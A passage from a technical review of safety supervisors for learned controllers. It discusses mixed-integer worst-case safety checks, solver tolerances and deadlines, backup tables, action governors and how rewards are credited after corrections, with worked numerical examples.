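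If E is constant, the last sum in the formula never changes, so the engineer can subtract it from bᵢ in advance. In the one-variable system, this moves the faces from ±4 to ±3.8. The worst-case check then becomes a nominal check against the smaller interval [−3.8, 3.8], and the predicted state of 3.9 fails it. Li and colleagues tighten their safe sets this way, using an operation called the Pontryagin difference. The predicted next state has to lie in the smaller interval, but the actual state may still be anywhere between −4 and 4.

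### When the check needs 0-1 variables

The swap works because both operations are maximisations. It fails if a minimum stands between them, as happens when the safe set is a union of several polytopes. The next state is safe if it lies in at least one of them, so the opponent has to push it out of all of them with the same disturbance. For each w, the polytope with the smallest violation now decides the outcome:

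J* = max over w of ( min over polytopes k of ( max over faces i of polytope k ) )

*Robust Control Policies given Formal Specifications in Uncertain Environments* (Frick, Wood and colleagues, 2017) deals with this structure in motion planning, where a car must change lanes without hitting other vehicles. The paper moves the minimum to the front, so a single polytope has to contain the next state for every disturbance. The resulting test is safe but too strict. Suppose the safe set [−4, 4] is stored as two pieces, [−4, 0] and [0, 4], and the nominal next state is 0. The actual next state lies between −0.2 and 0.2, which is inside the safe set, but neither piece contains that whole range. The stricter test gives a violation of 0.2 and rejects the action, whereas the exact J* is 0. In an example from the paper, two touching intervals move with the disturbance. Exactly one action chosen in advance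 works, and the stricter test rejects that one too.

Li and colleagues accept this loss in their governor. The governor uses 0-1 variables to select the polytope because it also searches for a replacement action. If M is too small in that program, it rules out possible actions, which makes the governor too conservative rather than unsafe. A supervisor that only checks a given action needs no 0-1 variables for the strict test. It can evaluate the formula for each polytope in turn and accept the action if any polytope passes.

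The exact test benefits from 0-1 variables when the set is a union of polytopes. To leave the union, the next state must violate at least one face of every polytope, so the program must select one face from each. Five polytopes with six faces each give 6⁵ = 7,776 selections, and ten give about 60 million. Solving 60 million linear programs is impractical, but a mixed-integer solver can rule out large groups of selections at once. The program of Bo and colleagues extends to unions if each polytope has its own set of 0-1 variables, exactly one of which equals 0, and all polytopes share the same z.

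0-1 variables can also enter through the model. An engineer may have learned f from data as a neural network with ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If the disturbance is one of the network's inputs, vᵢ is no longer affine in w. It consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, and the worst disturbance may lie at a kink inside W, so testing the corners is not enough. Chung and Kousik (2026), in *ShardNet*, and Tjeng and colleagues use the same encoding for a unit with input s and output r. If s lies between a negative bound ℓ and a positive bound h, the conditions are

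r ≥ s, r ≥ 0, r ≤ h·a, r ≤ s − ℓ(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

If a = 1, the first and last conditions force r = s, and r ≥ 0 then ensures s ≥ 0. If a = 0, the second and third force r = 0, and the first then ensures s ≤ 0. The bounds ℓ and h replace M here, and they must be true bounds for the same reason.

The supervisor can still solve a separate problem for each face, but each problem contains a 0-1 variable for every unit whose input can have either sign. Thirty such units allow about a billion combinations. A unit whose input keeps the same sign for every w in W needs no variable, because it either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero. Many units may be of this kind when x and u are fixed and W is small, provided that the engineer computes the bounds on their inputs for the current x and u. In tests on an image classifier, Tjeng and colleagues found that the average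 number of subproblems rose from about 2 to about 650 when they computed the bounds over all valid images instead of the small neighbourhood of the given image.

In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) encode the maximum of several affine functions over a polytope so that the fractional version of the encoding is as tight as possible. They report substantially shorter solution times when verifying image classifiers. The check for a single polytope and an affine model has exactly this structure, but the swap already removes the difficulty there. Their formulations are useful where the maximum lies inside a network and cannot be separated this way.

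A piecewise affine model, which follows different linear rules in different regions, needs 0-1 variables only if the disturbance affects which region applies. The test system of Li and colleagues is a mass on a spring whose stiffness drops from 1 to 0.8 newtons per metre beyond a displacement of 1.75 metres. The supervisor knows the current position, which determines the stiffness, so the model is affine in w. If a gust during the interval could open a relief valve or push the mass across the threshold, and the model switched accordingly, the engineer could use Chung and Kousik's encoding for piecewise models. It has one 0-1 variable per region, exactly one of which equals 1, and a large constant that switches off the rules of the other regions. With only a few regions, the engineer can again solve one linear program for each combination of region and face.

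### Models that are nonlinear in the disturbance

Bo and colleagues note that their program is linear only if w enters the model linearly. They add that nonlinear operations between x, u and w are allowed because x and u are constants, and give u²w and x/w as examples. They are right about u²w, which is a fixed number times w, but wrong about x/w, which is nonlinear in w even when x is fixed. A program that contains x/w is therefore not a mixed-integer linear program.

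Whether the reactor's next state is affine in the disturbance w depends on how the engineer computes it. The inlet concentration and temperature enter the differential equations linearly, but the next state comes from following these equations for six seconds. During that time, a warmer inlet raises the temperature, which speeds up the reaction and releases more heat, so the next state is nonlinear in w. A single Euler step, which multiplies the initial rate of change by the whole sampling time, makes it affine. Bo and colleagues do not state which method they used. At the reactor's steady state of 350 kelvin and 0.5 moles per litre, with the coolant at 300 kelvin, a single Euler step predicts that an inlet 2 kelvin warmer than normal raises the next temperature by 0.20 kelvin. Following the equations in small steps gives about 0.25 kelvin. The single Euler step makes the check linear, but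 here it underestimates the effect of the disturbance by about a fifth.

If the engineer keeps the nonlinear model, the swap still holds and there is still one problem per face, but each problem may have several peaks. Suppose the disturbance entered the one-variable system as 2.5w² + 0.25w instead of w, with the nominal next state again at 3.9. The next state would be 3.95 at w = −0.2 and 4.05 at w = 0.2. A local solver moves uphill from a starting point until it can improve no further, so if it started at −0.1, it would end at w = −0.2. It would return a margin of −0.05, and the supervisor would accept the action although the true J* is 0.05.

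Testing only the ends of the range is enough in this example, but not in general. Zagorowska and colleagues show that the worst case may lie in the interior of the uncertainty set, even for some systems with linear dynamics. If the disturbance entered as 0.2 − 5w², for instance, the worst value would be w = 0.

A local solver can therefore justify rejecting an action but not accepting it. If it finds a disturbance with a positive vᵢ, that disturbance proves the action unsafe, however the solver found it. If it finds none, J* may still be positive, because each disturbance it tried gives only a lower bound on J*, and accepting the action requires an upper bound. Tjeng and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers, where researchers had often tested defences only against heuristic attacks, and new attacks later broke defences that had seemed successful.

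Work on semi-infinite programs, which have finitely many variables but infinitely many constraints, shows why it matters to solve the worst-case search globally. *Automatic Scenario Generation for Robust Optimal Control Problems* (2022) cites proofs that adding one worst-case disturbance at a time converges, and these proofs require a global solution at every step. Harwood (2019), in *A note on semi-infinite program bounding methods*, gives a counterexample to a published claim that an approximate worst-case search is enough for a related method, and shows that the outcome depends on the kind of approximation. The prototype algorithm in *Bounding-Focused Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (2023) solves the worst-case problem globally in each round. It can use local solutions to choose further constraints, since a poor choice there does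 not invalidate the result. Zagorowska and colleagues obtain good results with local solvers, but they also derive bounds on the resulting error, and a supervisor would need such a bound to accept an action.

For a small W, an upper bound may take little computation. The engineer can replace the model by its linear approximation around w = 0, bound the largest possible error of that approximation over W, and add this bound to each vᵢ. If the sum is at or below zero for every face, the action is safe. Most of the calculation still uses the closed form. The engineer can also use interval arithmetic to show that each vᵢ only rises or only falls as each component of w increases, which places the worst case at a known corner of the box. The reactor is a good candidate for either method because it has two disturbances and a sampling time of six seconds.

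## Solving in time and trusting the solver's answer

The supervisor has to decide within one sampling time, even if the solver is still searching. Solvers also compute with rounded numbers, so a finished search can return a margin slightly different from J*.

### A lower and an upper bound

Solvers for mixed-integer programs mostly use a method called branch and bound, which maintains a lower and an upper bound on J*. The lower bound is the margin of the worst disturbance found so far. J* cannot be smaller, because that disturbance lies in W. The upper bound is a value that the solver has proved no disturbance's margin can exceed. The solver first computes it from an easier problem in which the 0-1 variables may take fractional values. It then branches by fixing one variable at 0 in one subproblem and at 1 in another, computes an upper bound for each, and keeps the larger as the new overall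 bound. It discards any subproblem whose upper bound does not exceed the lower bound, and it finishes when the two overall bounds meet.

Take the one-variable system at x = 3 with the proposed action u = 0.3 and M = 12. Suppose the solver tries w = 0 first, which gives a lower bound of −0.1. Allowing the integer variables to take fractional values gives an upper bound of 2, so J* lies between −0.1 and 2. The solver then branches on y₁. The larger of the two results is 0.1, at w = 0.2, so both bounds become 0.1 and J* = 0.1.

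If the search stops before it branches, the best solution found is still w = 0, with a margin of −0.1. If the supervisor uses this margin as J*, the search is no better than a nominal check, and the supervisor accepts the action even though the next state can reach 4.1.

### Deciding before the bounds meet

The supervisor needs only the sign of J*, which always lies between the two bounds. It can therefore stop the search early in two cases:

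- If the lower bound is above zero, J* is positive and the supervisor rejects the action.
- If the upper bound is zero or less, J* is not positive and the supervisor accepts the action.

In the example, finding w = 0.15 is enough to reject the action, because it takes the state to 4.05. Accepting an action takes more work. For the safe action u = 0.1, trying w = 0 gives a lower bound of −0.3, and the problem with fractions allowed again gives an upper bound of 2. The upper bound falls to −0.1 only after the solver has dealt with both values of y₁.

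Bo and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver that offers both stopping rules as settings. According to Gurobi's *Parameter Reference*, BestObjStop ends the search when a solution reaches a chosen value, and BestBdStop ends it when the proven bound reaches one. Both return the same status code, so the supervisor has to read the bounds to tell which rule ended the search. Gurobi recommends including a small tolerance in each value because rounding could otherwise keep the search running. For acceptance, the engineer should set the value far enough below zero that the bound is still negative after allowing for the tolerance.

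A good first guess speeds up the rejection of unsafe actions. An obvious candidate is the disturbance that was worst at the previous step. If it is harmful again, the search can end at once. The guess does not lower the upper bound, so it rarely speeds up the check of a safe action. When the search ends early, the harmful disturbance it finds may not be the worst one. This matters little for retraining in the reactor study, because the reward is −1,000 for any next state outside the safe set.

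### When time runs out

If the deadline arrives while the lower bound is at or below zero and the upper bound is positive, the sign of J* is unknown and the supervisor must reject the action. This rejects some safe actions but lets no unsafe action through. The software has to state this rule explicitly, because a solver that reaches its time limit usually returns the best solution it has found, and the value of that solution can be mistaken for J*.

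The solver's own time limit is not a reliable deadline. Gurobi's *Parameter Groups* warns that the solver may run well past a limit before checking it. A separate timer should therefore enforce the deadline and trigger a backup action if the solver has not returned a decision by then.

In many control problems the solver computes the action itself, and stopping early may only make that action slightly worse. In *A Hybrid Perspective on Suboptimal Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming*, Fina and Petersen (2025) simulated such a controller for a spacecraft manoeuvring near another, with a new decision every five minutes. The controlled system was stable with time limits of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08 seconds. It was unstable at 0.04 seconds, because the solver had not made enough progress, and unexpectedly at 0.07 seconds, where they suspect numerical trouble. So even if a time limit works in tests,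 a longer one may not. Fina and Petersen also point out that theory gives no convergence rate for mixed-integer solvers, so an engineer cannot calculate how close the bounds will be after a given time.

### Tolerances and the direction of the error

Because of rounding, a solver cannot enforce every constraint exactly. It treats a constraint as satisfied if the violation is below the feasibility tolerance, which is 10⁻⁶ by default in Gurobi. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* defines the integrality tolerance as the largest distance from a whole number at which a variable still counts as whole, which is 10⁻⁵ by default.

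In the safety check, the feasibility tolerance allows z and w to exceed their limits by up to 10⁻⁶ each. In the one-variable system, the returned margin can therefore be up to 2 × 10⁻⁶ too high.

The integrality tolerance can cause larger errors because the big-M constant multiplies it. A value of y₁ = 0.00001 counts as zero, yet it raises the limit of the active face by 0.00001 × M, which is 0.00012 for M = 12 and 10 for M = 1,000,000. No action in the example has a true margin below −3.8, so with the larger constant the supervisor could reject every action. In a user's model discussed in the forum thread *Unexpected rouding errors* (2015), the same effect allowed a quantity to reach 0.045 when its 0-1 variable counted as zero. Gurobi advises users to avoid large constants and to write such on-off rules as indicator constraints instead.

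Both tolerances loosen the constraints, which can only raise the maximum, so on their own they lead the check to reject safe actions. In the governor of Li and colleagues, the 0-1 variables switch on the safety requirements for a replacement action, so loosening the constraints can instead allow an unsafe action. An oversized constant M can make the governor unsafe in this way. With M = 1,000, an integrality tolerance of 10⁻⁵ weakens the active requirement by 0.01. If that requirement is a distance in metres, the car may end up a centimetre inside the forbidden region.

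A third tolerance can lower the returned margin in the safety check. The optimality tolerance, also 10⁻⁶ by default, sets how slight a further improvement must be for the solver to ignore it. Suppose one disturbance is a pressure that varies by up to 500,000 pascals either way, and each additional pascal raises z by 0.0000009. The solver may ignore this slope because it is below the tolerance and leave the pressure at the wrong end of its range, which makes z too low by 0.9. Measuring the pressure in kilopascals avoids the problem because the slope becomes 0.0009. Gurobi therefore recommends units in which the smallest meaningful coefficient is at least ten times the tolerance.

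Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* states that solutions can violate constraints by more than the tolerance when a model is ill-conditioned, meaning that small rounding errors grow large during the calculation. For mixed-integer programs, Gurobi cannot mathematically prove that the solution it returns is optimal.

### A safety margin

The supervisor can tolerate small errors by accepting an action only if the upper bound is at or below −δ, where δ is larger than any error that could make the bound too low. For the one-variable system, δ = 0.001 is a thousand times the feasibility tolerance and barely reduces performance. The margin needs to be generous. *Automating Idealness Proofs for Binary Programs with Application to Rectangle Packing*, a 2026 paper that uses Gurobi to support mathematical proofs, reports that spurious solutions within the tolerances become easier to produce as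 the gap between true and false shrinks, so it uses a relatively large gap in its computations.

The safe set must leave room for δ. At x = 4, even the strongest push gives J* = 0, so a supervisor that required −0.001 or less would reject every action there. The engineer can make room by computing the safe set for a slightly larger disturbance. With |w| ≤ 0.202 instead of 0.2, the largest safe set shrinks from [−4, 4] to [−3.99, 3.99]. From each state in the smaller set, some action has a true margin of −0.002 or less against the real disturbance, so it passes the −0.001 threshold even if the tolerances raise the result by 0.001.

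### Can a proof of safety be false?

Researchers who verify neural networks have studied this question because they use similar programs to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's answer. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) calls a proof a false certificate if it holds in exact arithmetic but fails when a computer runs the network in floating-point arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used networks built to mislead verifiers to show that even verifiers that are correct in exact arithmetic can issue false certificates.

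This gap does not affect the safety check of a learned controller's output, because the supervisor receives u as a finished number, after all the rounding inside the network. The number it checks must be the one that reaches the equipment. If the coolant system rounds its set point to the nearest tenth of a kelvin, the supervisor should check the rounded value.

Errors in the verifier itself are more relevant here. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading verifiers on 225 problems for which "robust" was mathematically proven to be the correct answer. Several verifiers wrongly reported some of these networks as not robust, mainly because of numerical tolerances, for example when the permitted change to the input was 99.9% of the largest one the network could withstand. In a safety supervisor, such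 an error would cause a safe action to be rejected. In a separate test on networks that were not robust, one popular verifier wrongly certified some of them because of a bug in how it handled requirements that at least one of several conditions hold. The developers have since fixed it. The safety check has a requirement of this kind, because a state leaves the safe set by violating at least one face. A numerical margin would not protect against such a bug.

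The supervisor can confirm a rejection by putting the reported disturbance into the model and calculating the next state. Confirming an acceptance requires evidence about every w in W. If the model is affine in w and W is a polytope, linear programming provides this evidence by finding non-negative weights for the inequalities that define W, such that their weighted sum gives an upper bound on vᵢ. For u = 0.1 in the example, v₁ = −0.3 + w, and the inequality w ≤ 0.2 with weight 1 proves that v₁ ≤ −0.1. The same argument with −w ≤ 0.2 gives v₂ ≤ −7.5. These two bounds prove that the action is safe under the model, and anyone can check them without trusting the solver.

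*Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) follows this pattern by solving the program in ordinary rounded arithmetic and then validating the result with exact fractions. Calculating with fractions can take up most of the running time in large problems, but the reactor has only two disturbances. For checks that need 0-1 variables, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) introduces an exact mode for mixed-integer linear programs in SCIP, another widely used solver. This mode can certify the branch-and-bound search but generally not the simplifications the solver makes beforehand.

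### How long the check takes

The reactor's programs took an average of 0.20 seconds each to solve on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-10700 processor. When the learned controller proposes a safe action, the supervisor solves only one program per 6-second interval. After a rejection, each retraining update requires ten programs, or about 2 seconds, and Bo and colleagues conclude that two updates fit into an interval. If the supervisor also checks the original proposal and the new one after each update, the total is 23 programs and 4.6 seconds.

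In the cruise-control study, Li and colleagues measured an average of about 0.03 seconds per program, with a sampling time of 0.5 seconds. Their governor was faster even though it also searches for a replacement action. The two studies used different computers, solvers and software, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is faster. Part of the 0.20 seconds may have gone to building each program in Python and passing it to Gurobi.

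Neither average limits the longest solve time. An average of 0.20 seconds implies only that at most one check in 30 takes 6 seconds or longer, which at ten checks per minute could still mean a missed deadline every three minutes. The governor's average allows about one step in 17 to exceed the sampling time. Overruns may be far rarer in practice, but showing this requires the longest measured times or, better, an upper limit derived from the algorithm.

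Retraining has much less time to spare than a single check. One program can take 30 times the average and still finish within the interval, but the 23 programs in retraining together take more than 6 seconds if their average rises to 0.27 seconds. All 23 start from the same state, so a state that slows one may slow them all.

For a single polytope, an affine model and a box-shaped W, a limit on the check's computation time is easy to derive, because the closed formula needs the same number of operations every time. This limit is harder to derive when the model contains a neural network. On 14 of the problems that Troxell and colleagues constructed, one verifier solved them all in an average of 21 seconds, while another solved only two within the ten-minute limit. An engineer who uses such a model should measure how often the check reaches its deadline under realistic conditions.

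## What happens when an action is rejected

After a rejection, the system still needs an action before the sampling time ends. In the one-variable system at x = 3, the next state can be as high as 3.6 + u + 0.2, so the safe actions range from −1 to 0.2. A proposed action of 0.3 is just outside this range. The supervisor can request another action from the policy, look up a stored action, compute the safe action nearest to the proposed one, or switch to a backup policy.

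### Retraining at the same state

Bo and colleagues let the policy try again and keep a stored table in reserve. Their algorithm repeats these steps at every sampling instant:

1. The policy proposes an action u for the measured state x.
2. The supervisor solves the mixed-integer program, which returns J* and the worst disturbance w*. If J* ≤ 0, it applies u and waits for the next instant.
3. If J* > 0, it computes the next state that u and w* would produce and assigns the penalty for leaving the safe set, −1,000 for the reactor. The training program updates the policy with this record, and the loop returns to step 1 with the same x.
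4. If the policy has already had maxItr updates, a number that the engineer chooses, the supervisor takes an action from the backup table instead.

The rejected actions exist only in the model and never reach the reactor. An action receives the penalty if any disturbance in W makes it unsafe, so the policy learns to meet the supervisor's criterion.

A constant penalty gives little guidance, however. Bo and colleagues used ten records for each update on the reactor. Suppose the one-variable policy draws its proposals at random around 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At x = 3, about one proposal in six is safe, so ten proposals will probably include a safe one. At x = 3.9, only actions from −1 to −0.88 are safe. If the policy's proposals scatter around −0.5 there, all ten will almost certainly receive −1,000, and the records will not show whether a stronger or a weaker push would be better.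 A penalty that grew with J* would show that a stronger push is better, since J* falls from 0.38 at u = −0.5 to 0.28 at u = −0.6.

Retraining also takes time, during which the coolant stays at its previous temperature. Two updates fit into the 6-second interval, but they leave less than two seconds for the new temperature to act, whereas the model assumes that it acts for all six. An engineer can avoid this by computing each action one interval ahead, but then the supervisor has to start from a predicted state, which adds uncertainty.

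Retraining has a lasting benefit. In the reactor simulations, the retrained policy failed far less often than the original when both ran without a supervisor. But a neural network uses the same weights for all states, so an update based on one state can make the policy worse in others. The supervisor would reject any unsafe proposals that result, but it would not restore lost performance.

A larger maxItr gives the policy more chances to find a safe action but takes more time. Bo and colleagues also allow maxItr = 0, in which case the controller uses the table after every rejection, without retraining. Whether unlimited retraining must eventually find a safe action has to be settled in the proof. With a finite limit, the guarantee depends on the table.

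### Filling the backup table

The table has to cover the whole safe set because nobody knows in advance where retraining will fail. Bo and colleagues suggest three sources for the table's actions, all of which must be used carefully.

A replacement action can come from another control law that stabilises the system without being optimal. Such a law provides an action for every state, but the state may still leave the safe set. In the one-variable system without disturbances, the rule u = −0.22x shrinks the state by 2% per step. With disturbances, the rule gives u = −0.88 at x = 4, and the next state can be 4.12.

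Another option is to draw random actions until one passes the check. This works well in the middle of the set but badly near its edge. At x = 3.9, safe actions make up 6% of the available range, so finding one takes about 17 draws on average. At x = 3.99 it takes about 170, and at x = 4 the only safe action is −1, which random draws will practically never hit.

The computation of the safe set can also supply actions, since some algorithms find the safe actions for each state. With the graph algorithm of Decardi-Nelson and Liu, the engineer would have to check these actions again, because the algorithm can keep a cell that needs different actions for different disturbances. Bo and colleagues do not say which source of actions they used for the reactor.

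A finite table has to cover infinitely many states. Suppose it stores u = 0.2 for x = 3 and the supervisor uses the nearest entry. At x = 3.2, this action can take the state to 4.24. The algorithm applies table actions without checking them, so it would not detect the error. Each row therefore needs an action that is safe for a whole region of states. In the example, two rows are enough, one with −1 for states from 0 to 4 and one with +1 for states from −4 to 0.

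For some safe sets, no finite table works. The interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is also a safe set of the one-variable system, but each of its states has exactly one safe action, u = −1.2x, so a finite table would fail at almost every state. In the interval from −0.3 to 0.3, each action is safe for a stretch of states about 0.17 wide, so four rows can cover the set.

For the reactor, the cell-by-cell invariance test suggested earlier would also produce a table listing the coolant temperature found for each cell. Like the safe set, the table becomes impractical with more than a few state variables.

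### The nearest safe action

The action governor of Li and colleagues computes a replacement instead of waiting for the policy to find one. At every step it solves this problem, where u₀ is the proposed action and R is the safe set:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over u in U, subject to f(x, u, w) in R for every w in W.

The norm can weight the components of the action differently, for example so that a change in steering counts more than a change in braking. If u₀ is safe, the solution is u₀, so the governor needs no separate check. At x = 3, the governor changes the proposed action from 0.3 to 0.2.

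With the linear model and the tightened safe set of Li and colleagues, the predicted state in the example, 3.6 + u, must lie between −3.8 and 3.8. If R is convex, the remaining problem is a quadratic program, with a squared objective and linear constraints. Any local minimum is also global, and standard solvers find the solution quickly.

The safe region of Li and colleagues can be non-convex because it is everything outside a set of unsafe polytopes, such as obstacles. Suppose the states between 3.2 and 3.5 are also off limits in the example, perhaps because a machine resonates there. The remaining intervals, [−4, 3.2] and [3.5, 4], together still form a safe set. At x = 3, the safe actions are now those from −1 to −0.6, which keep the state below the band, and those from 0.1 to 0.2, which move it above the band.

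The governor has to choose between these two ranges, and linear constraints alone cannot express an "or". It therefore uses a 0-1 variable for each face of the unsafe polytope. With x̄ = 3.6 + u and a large enough constant M, the constraints for the band are

- x̄ ≤ 3.0 + M(1 − δ₁)
- x̄ ≥ 3.7 − M(1 − δ₂)
- δ₁ + δ₂ = 1, with each δ equal to 0 or 1.

The limits 3.0 and 3.7 allow for a disturbance of 0.2 on either side of the band. If δ₁ = 1, the state must stay below the band, and if δ₂ = 1, it must end up above it. Each additional unsafe polytope adds its own group of variables. The problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program because it has a squared objective and 0-1 variables.

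Because the governor searches over the action u, it needs a simpler model than the check does, one that is also affine in u. Over six seconds, the coolant temperature affects the reactor's next state nonlinearly. An exact search for the nearest safe temperature would be a semi-infinite program. Since the reactor has only one action variable, the supervisor could instead check a list of candidate temperatures and take the nearest one that passes. But at 0.20 seconds per check, checking 31 temperatures one kelvin apart would take 6.2 seconds, which is longer than the six-second step.

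The governor's program has a solution at every step only if the safe set is invariant. When the set is computed round by round, every state in the limit set has, for each round, an action that keeps the next state in that round's set, but the action may differ between rounds. Li and colleagues identify a sufficient condition for a single action to work for all rounds: from some round on, the sets of safe state-action pairs are non-empty, closed and bounded. In practice the computation stops after finitely many rounds, so the governor may reach a state where its program has no solution. The governor's definition does not specify an action for that case.

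### A backup policy and a set the state may leave

In *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add a fallback, which their 2026 revision describes in detail. It uses a nominal policy, an ordinary control rule that steers the system towards a target v, such as a set point. The engineer computes a set of pairs (x, v) with two properties:

- Safety: starting from x with the target fixed at v, the nominal policy respects all limits for ever, whatever the disturbances.
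- Returnability: the state, paired with the same v, comes back to the set sooner or later.

An invariant set is the special case in which the state is always back after one step.

At every step, the generalized governor searches for the action closest to the proposal after which the next state is certain to belong to some pair in the set. If there is none, it applies the nominal policy's action. If the current state belongs to a pair in the set, the governor chooses the target that brings this action closest to the proposal. Otherwise, it keeps the previous target, because the safety property assumes a constant target. If the search succeeds at the first step, the nominal policy can take over safely at any later step.

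The car approaching a wall shows why this is useful. At 59 metres and 15 metres per second, it could still stop before the wall, but not within the smaller set, which ended at 60 metres. If the nominal policy brakes and then reverses to the 50-metre mark, the car stops at 81.5 metres and comes back. If the smaller set contains only states from which the car can stop in time, the set is returnable, and the generalized governor can use it. But the governor does not use the learned controller's actions until the car is nearly back.

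For systems with finitely many states, Fang and colleagues start the set with pairs close to a steady state, where the nominal policy keeps the system safe. They then add a pair if every disturbance leads from it to a pair already in the set. Stopping early leaves the set too small but still safe, unlike stopping round-by-round pruning early. The engineer can also drop some of the added pairs to save memory, and the rest will still be returnable.

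The method has two limitations. It includes only states that the nominal policy can handle, even if another action would be safe. For a continuous system, it also rounds each predicted state to the nearest grid point, so the guarantee applies to the rounded model.

For linear systems with convex limits, Fang and colleagues use an invariant set instead. The nominal policy's action then always satisfies the governor's constraints, so the governor only has to solve a quadratic program and never needs the fallback.

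### Returning control to the learned policy

A supervisor that switches to a backup controller also has to decide when to switch back. If the learned controller resumes too early, it may repeat its mistake, and the two controllers could alternate indefinitely. Bo and colleagues have no rule for when to switch back. After a table action, their policy proposes the next action.

In *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026) propose a supervisor for mobile robots that judges a learned action only after the robot has carried it out. The supervisor measures progress with a storage function V, which is never negative and should fall as the robot approaches its goal. If V falls too little, or the robot leaves the region the engineer has certified for the learned policy, a backup controller takes over. By then the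 last learned action may have increased V, and Heydari Shahna and colleagues call this increase a debt. The learned policy resumes only when the backup controller has lowered V from its value at the takeover by more than the largest possible debt.

Suppose V is 10 at the first takeover, the largest debt is 0.5 and the required reduction is 0.8. V then falls by at least 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 between takeovers, so there can be at most 34 takeovers. Heydari Shahna and colleagues prove that the robot then reaches its goal in finite time, under conditions that an engineer has to verify beforehand. One is that the backup controller can recover from any state that a rejected action leads to. Bo and colleagues don't need this condition because they check each action before applying it.

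In 20 matched pairs of simulations, the robot reached its goal in all 20 runs with the debt rule and in 18 without it, a small difference. In 24 trials on a 6,000-kilogram robot, the backup controller took control eight times and returned it each time. Heydari Shahna and colleagues state that they did not verify the conditions of their proof for this robot.

### Availability, computation and performance

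| Response | A safe action is certain if | Computation after a rejection | Action applied at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with a backup table | every row is safe for all the states it covers | ten checks per update, then a look-up | any from −1 to 0.2 |
| Action governor | the safe set is invariant and the solver finishes in time | one quadratic program, with 0-1 variables if the set is non-convex | 0.2 |
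| Generalized governor | the set is safe and returnable, and the first search succeeds | the same program, then the nominal policy if it has no solution | 0.2 |

A table look-up and the evaluation of a simple nominal policy whose target is already known both take a short and predictable time. Retraining and solving a mixed-integer program each need a table or a nominal policy as a backup, because the time they take is not short and predictable.

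Li and colleagues propose avoiding the solver by training a neural network to imitate the governor, for applications that can tolerate slight violations. Even a small error can take the state outside the safe set. If the network returns 0.21 instead of 0.2 at x = 3, for example, the state can reach 4.01, which is outside the set. Checking the network's output would catch such errors, but the supervisor would again need a fallback.

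In the example, the governor changes the proposal by only 0.1, whereas the table row with −1 changes it by 1.3. But the nearest action is not necessarily the one with the highest reward. With the forbidden band, the governor replaces a proposal of −0.2 with 0.1, which pushes the state up when the policy would have pushed it down. Bo and colleagues criticise safety filters for considering only safety, but acknowledge that their own table has the same weakness.

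The nearest safe action also tends to leave no margin for error. At x = 3, the action 0.2 can take the state to 4, where −1 is the only safe action. If the policy keeps proposing large positive actions, the governor will hold the state close to the edge of the safe set, where a small error in the model or the solver can push it out. Requiring a safety margin, like the one used for the solver's tolerances, reduces this risk.

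### Which action earns the reward

If the policy keeps learning during operation, the training program has to credit the reward to an action. After a correction, that could be either the proposed action, 0.3, or the applied action, 0.2.

Li and colleagues use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. They credit the proposed action, 0.3, with the reward from the applied action, 0.2, so the policy learns as if the governor were part of the system. The policy can try any action safely, which they expect to help it converge to the optimal policy. But at x = 3, every proposal from 0.2 to 1 leads to the same applied action and earns the same reward. Training therefore does not favor 0.2 over 1, and the policy may be unsafe if someone later removes the governor.

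Fang and colleagues also assign the reward to the proposed action, but they subtract a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. With a coefficient of 50, the penalty is 5 for a proposal of 0.3 that is corrected by 0.1, and 40 for a proposal of 1 that is corrected by 0.8. Unlike the constant −1,000 for the reactor, this penalty shrinks as the proposal gets closer to the safe actions, so the policy can learn in which direction they lie.

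Crediting the applied action would describe the physical system correctly, but the estimate for 0.3 would never change. If that estimate started too high, the policy would keep proposing 0.3. Bo and colleagues avoid the question during retraining by crediting each rejected proposal with the outcome the model predicts for it and not training on table actions.

Corrections can also disrupt training methods that improve the policy by following gradients, as Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. When a fixed backup action replaces the proposal, changing the proposal slightly does not affect what happens next, so the gradient carries no information. Treating the filter as part of the system helps only partly, because different proposals still lead to the same outcome. Sudden switches between the policy and the backup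 also make the estimated rewards noisier.

Cao and colleagues therefore blend the proposal u with a backup action u_b:

applied action = (1 − λ)u + λu_b

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the risk in the current state. With u = 0.3, u_b = −1 and λ = 0.2, the applied action is 0.04, which is safe at x = 3. A small change in the proposal changes the applied action by 80% as much, so the gradient remains useful. Blending also reduces the random variation the policy uses to explore, and λ = 0.5 halves its standard deviation.

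A blended action can still be unsafe. Cao and colleagues derive λ from a limit on the probability of an unsafe action and approximate how the safety margin changes between the two actions, which is weaker than a guarantee for every w in W. If the safe set is non-convex, even a blend of two safe actions can be unsafe. With the forbidden band, 0.1 and −1 are both safe at x = 3, but the action halfway between them, −0.45, can take the state to 3.35, inside the band. The supervisor would therefore have to check the blended action and replace it if it failed.

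## What is proved: staying in the safe set, and what convergence requires

After rejecting an action, a supervisor must find a safe one, whichever state in the safe set the system is in. Bo and colleagues prove that their supervisor always does, but they assume it has unlimited time to retrain the policy. They prove only invariance, meaning that the system stays in the safe set, so convergence needs a further condition.

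### The theorem and its induction

Theorem 2 of Bo and colleagues covers systems with disturbances. Its hypotheses are:

- The system follows x⁺ = f(x, u, w), and w always lies in the bounded set W.
- R is a known robust control invariant set that contains the initial state x₀.
- The policy has completed an offline training program that starts from states in R, penalises every departure from R and then resets the state to its previous value.
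- The policy's exploration rate, which measures how random its proposals are, is not zero.
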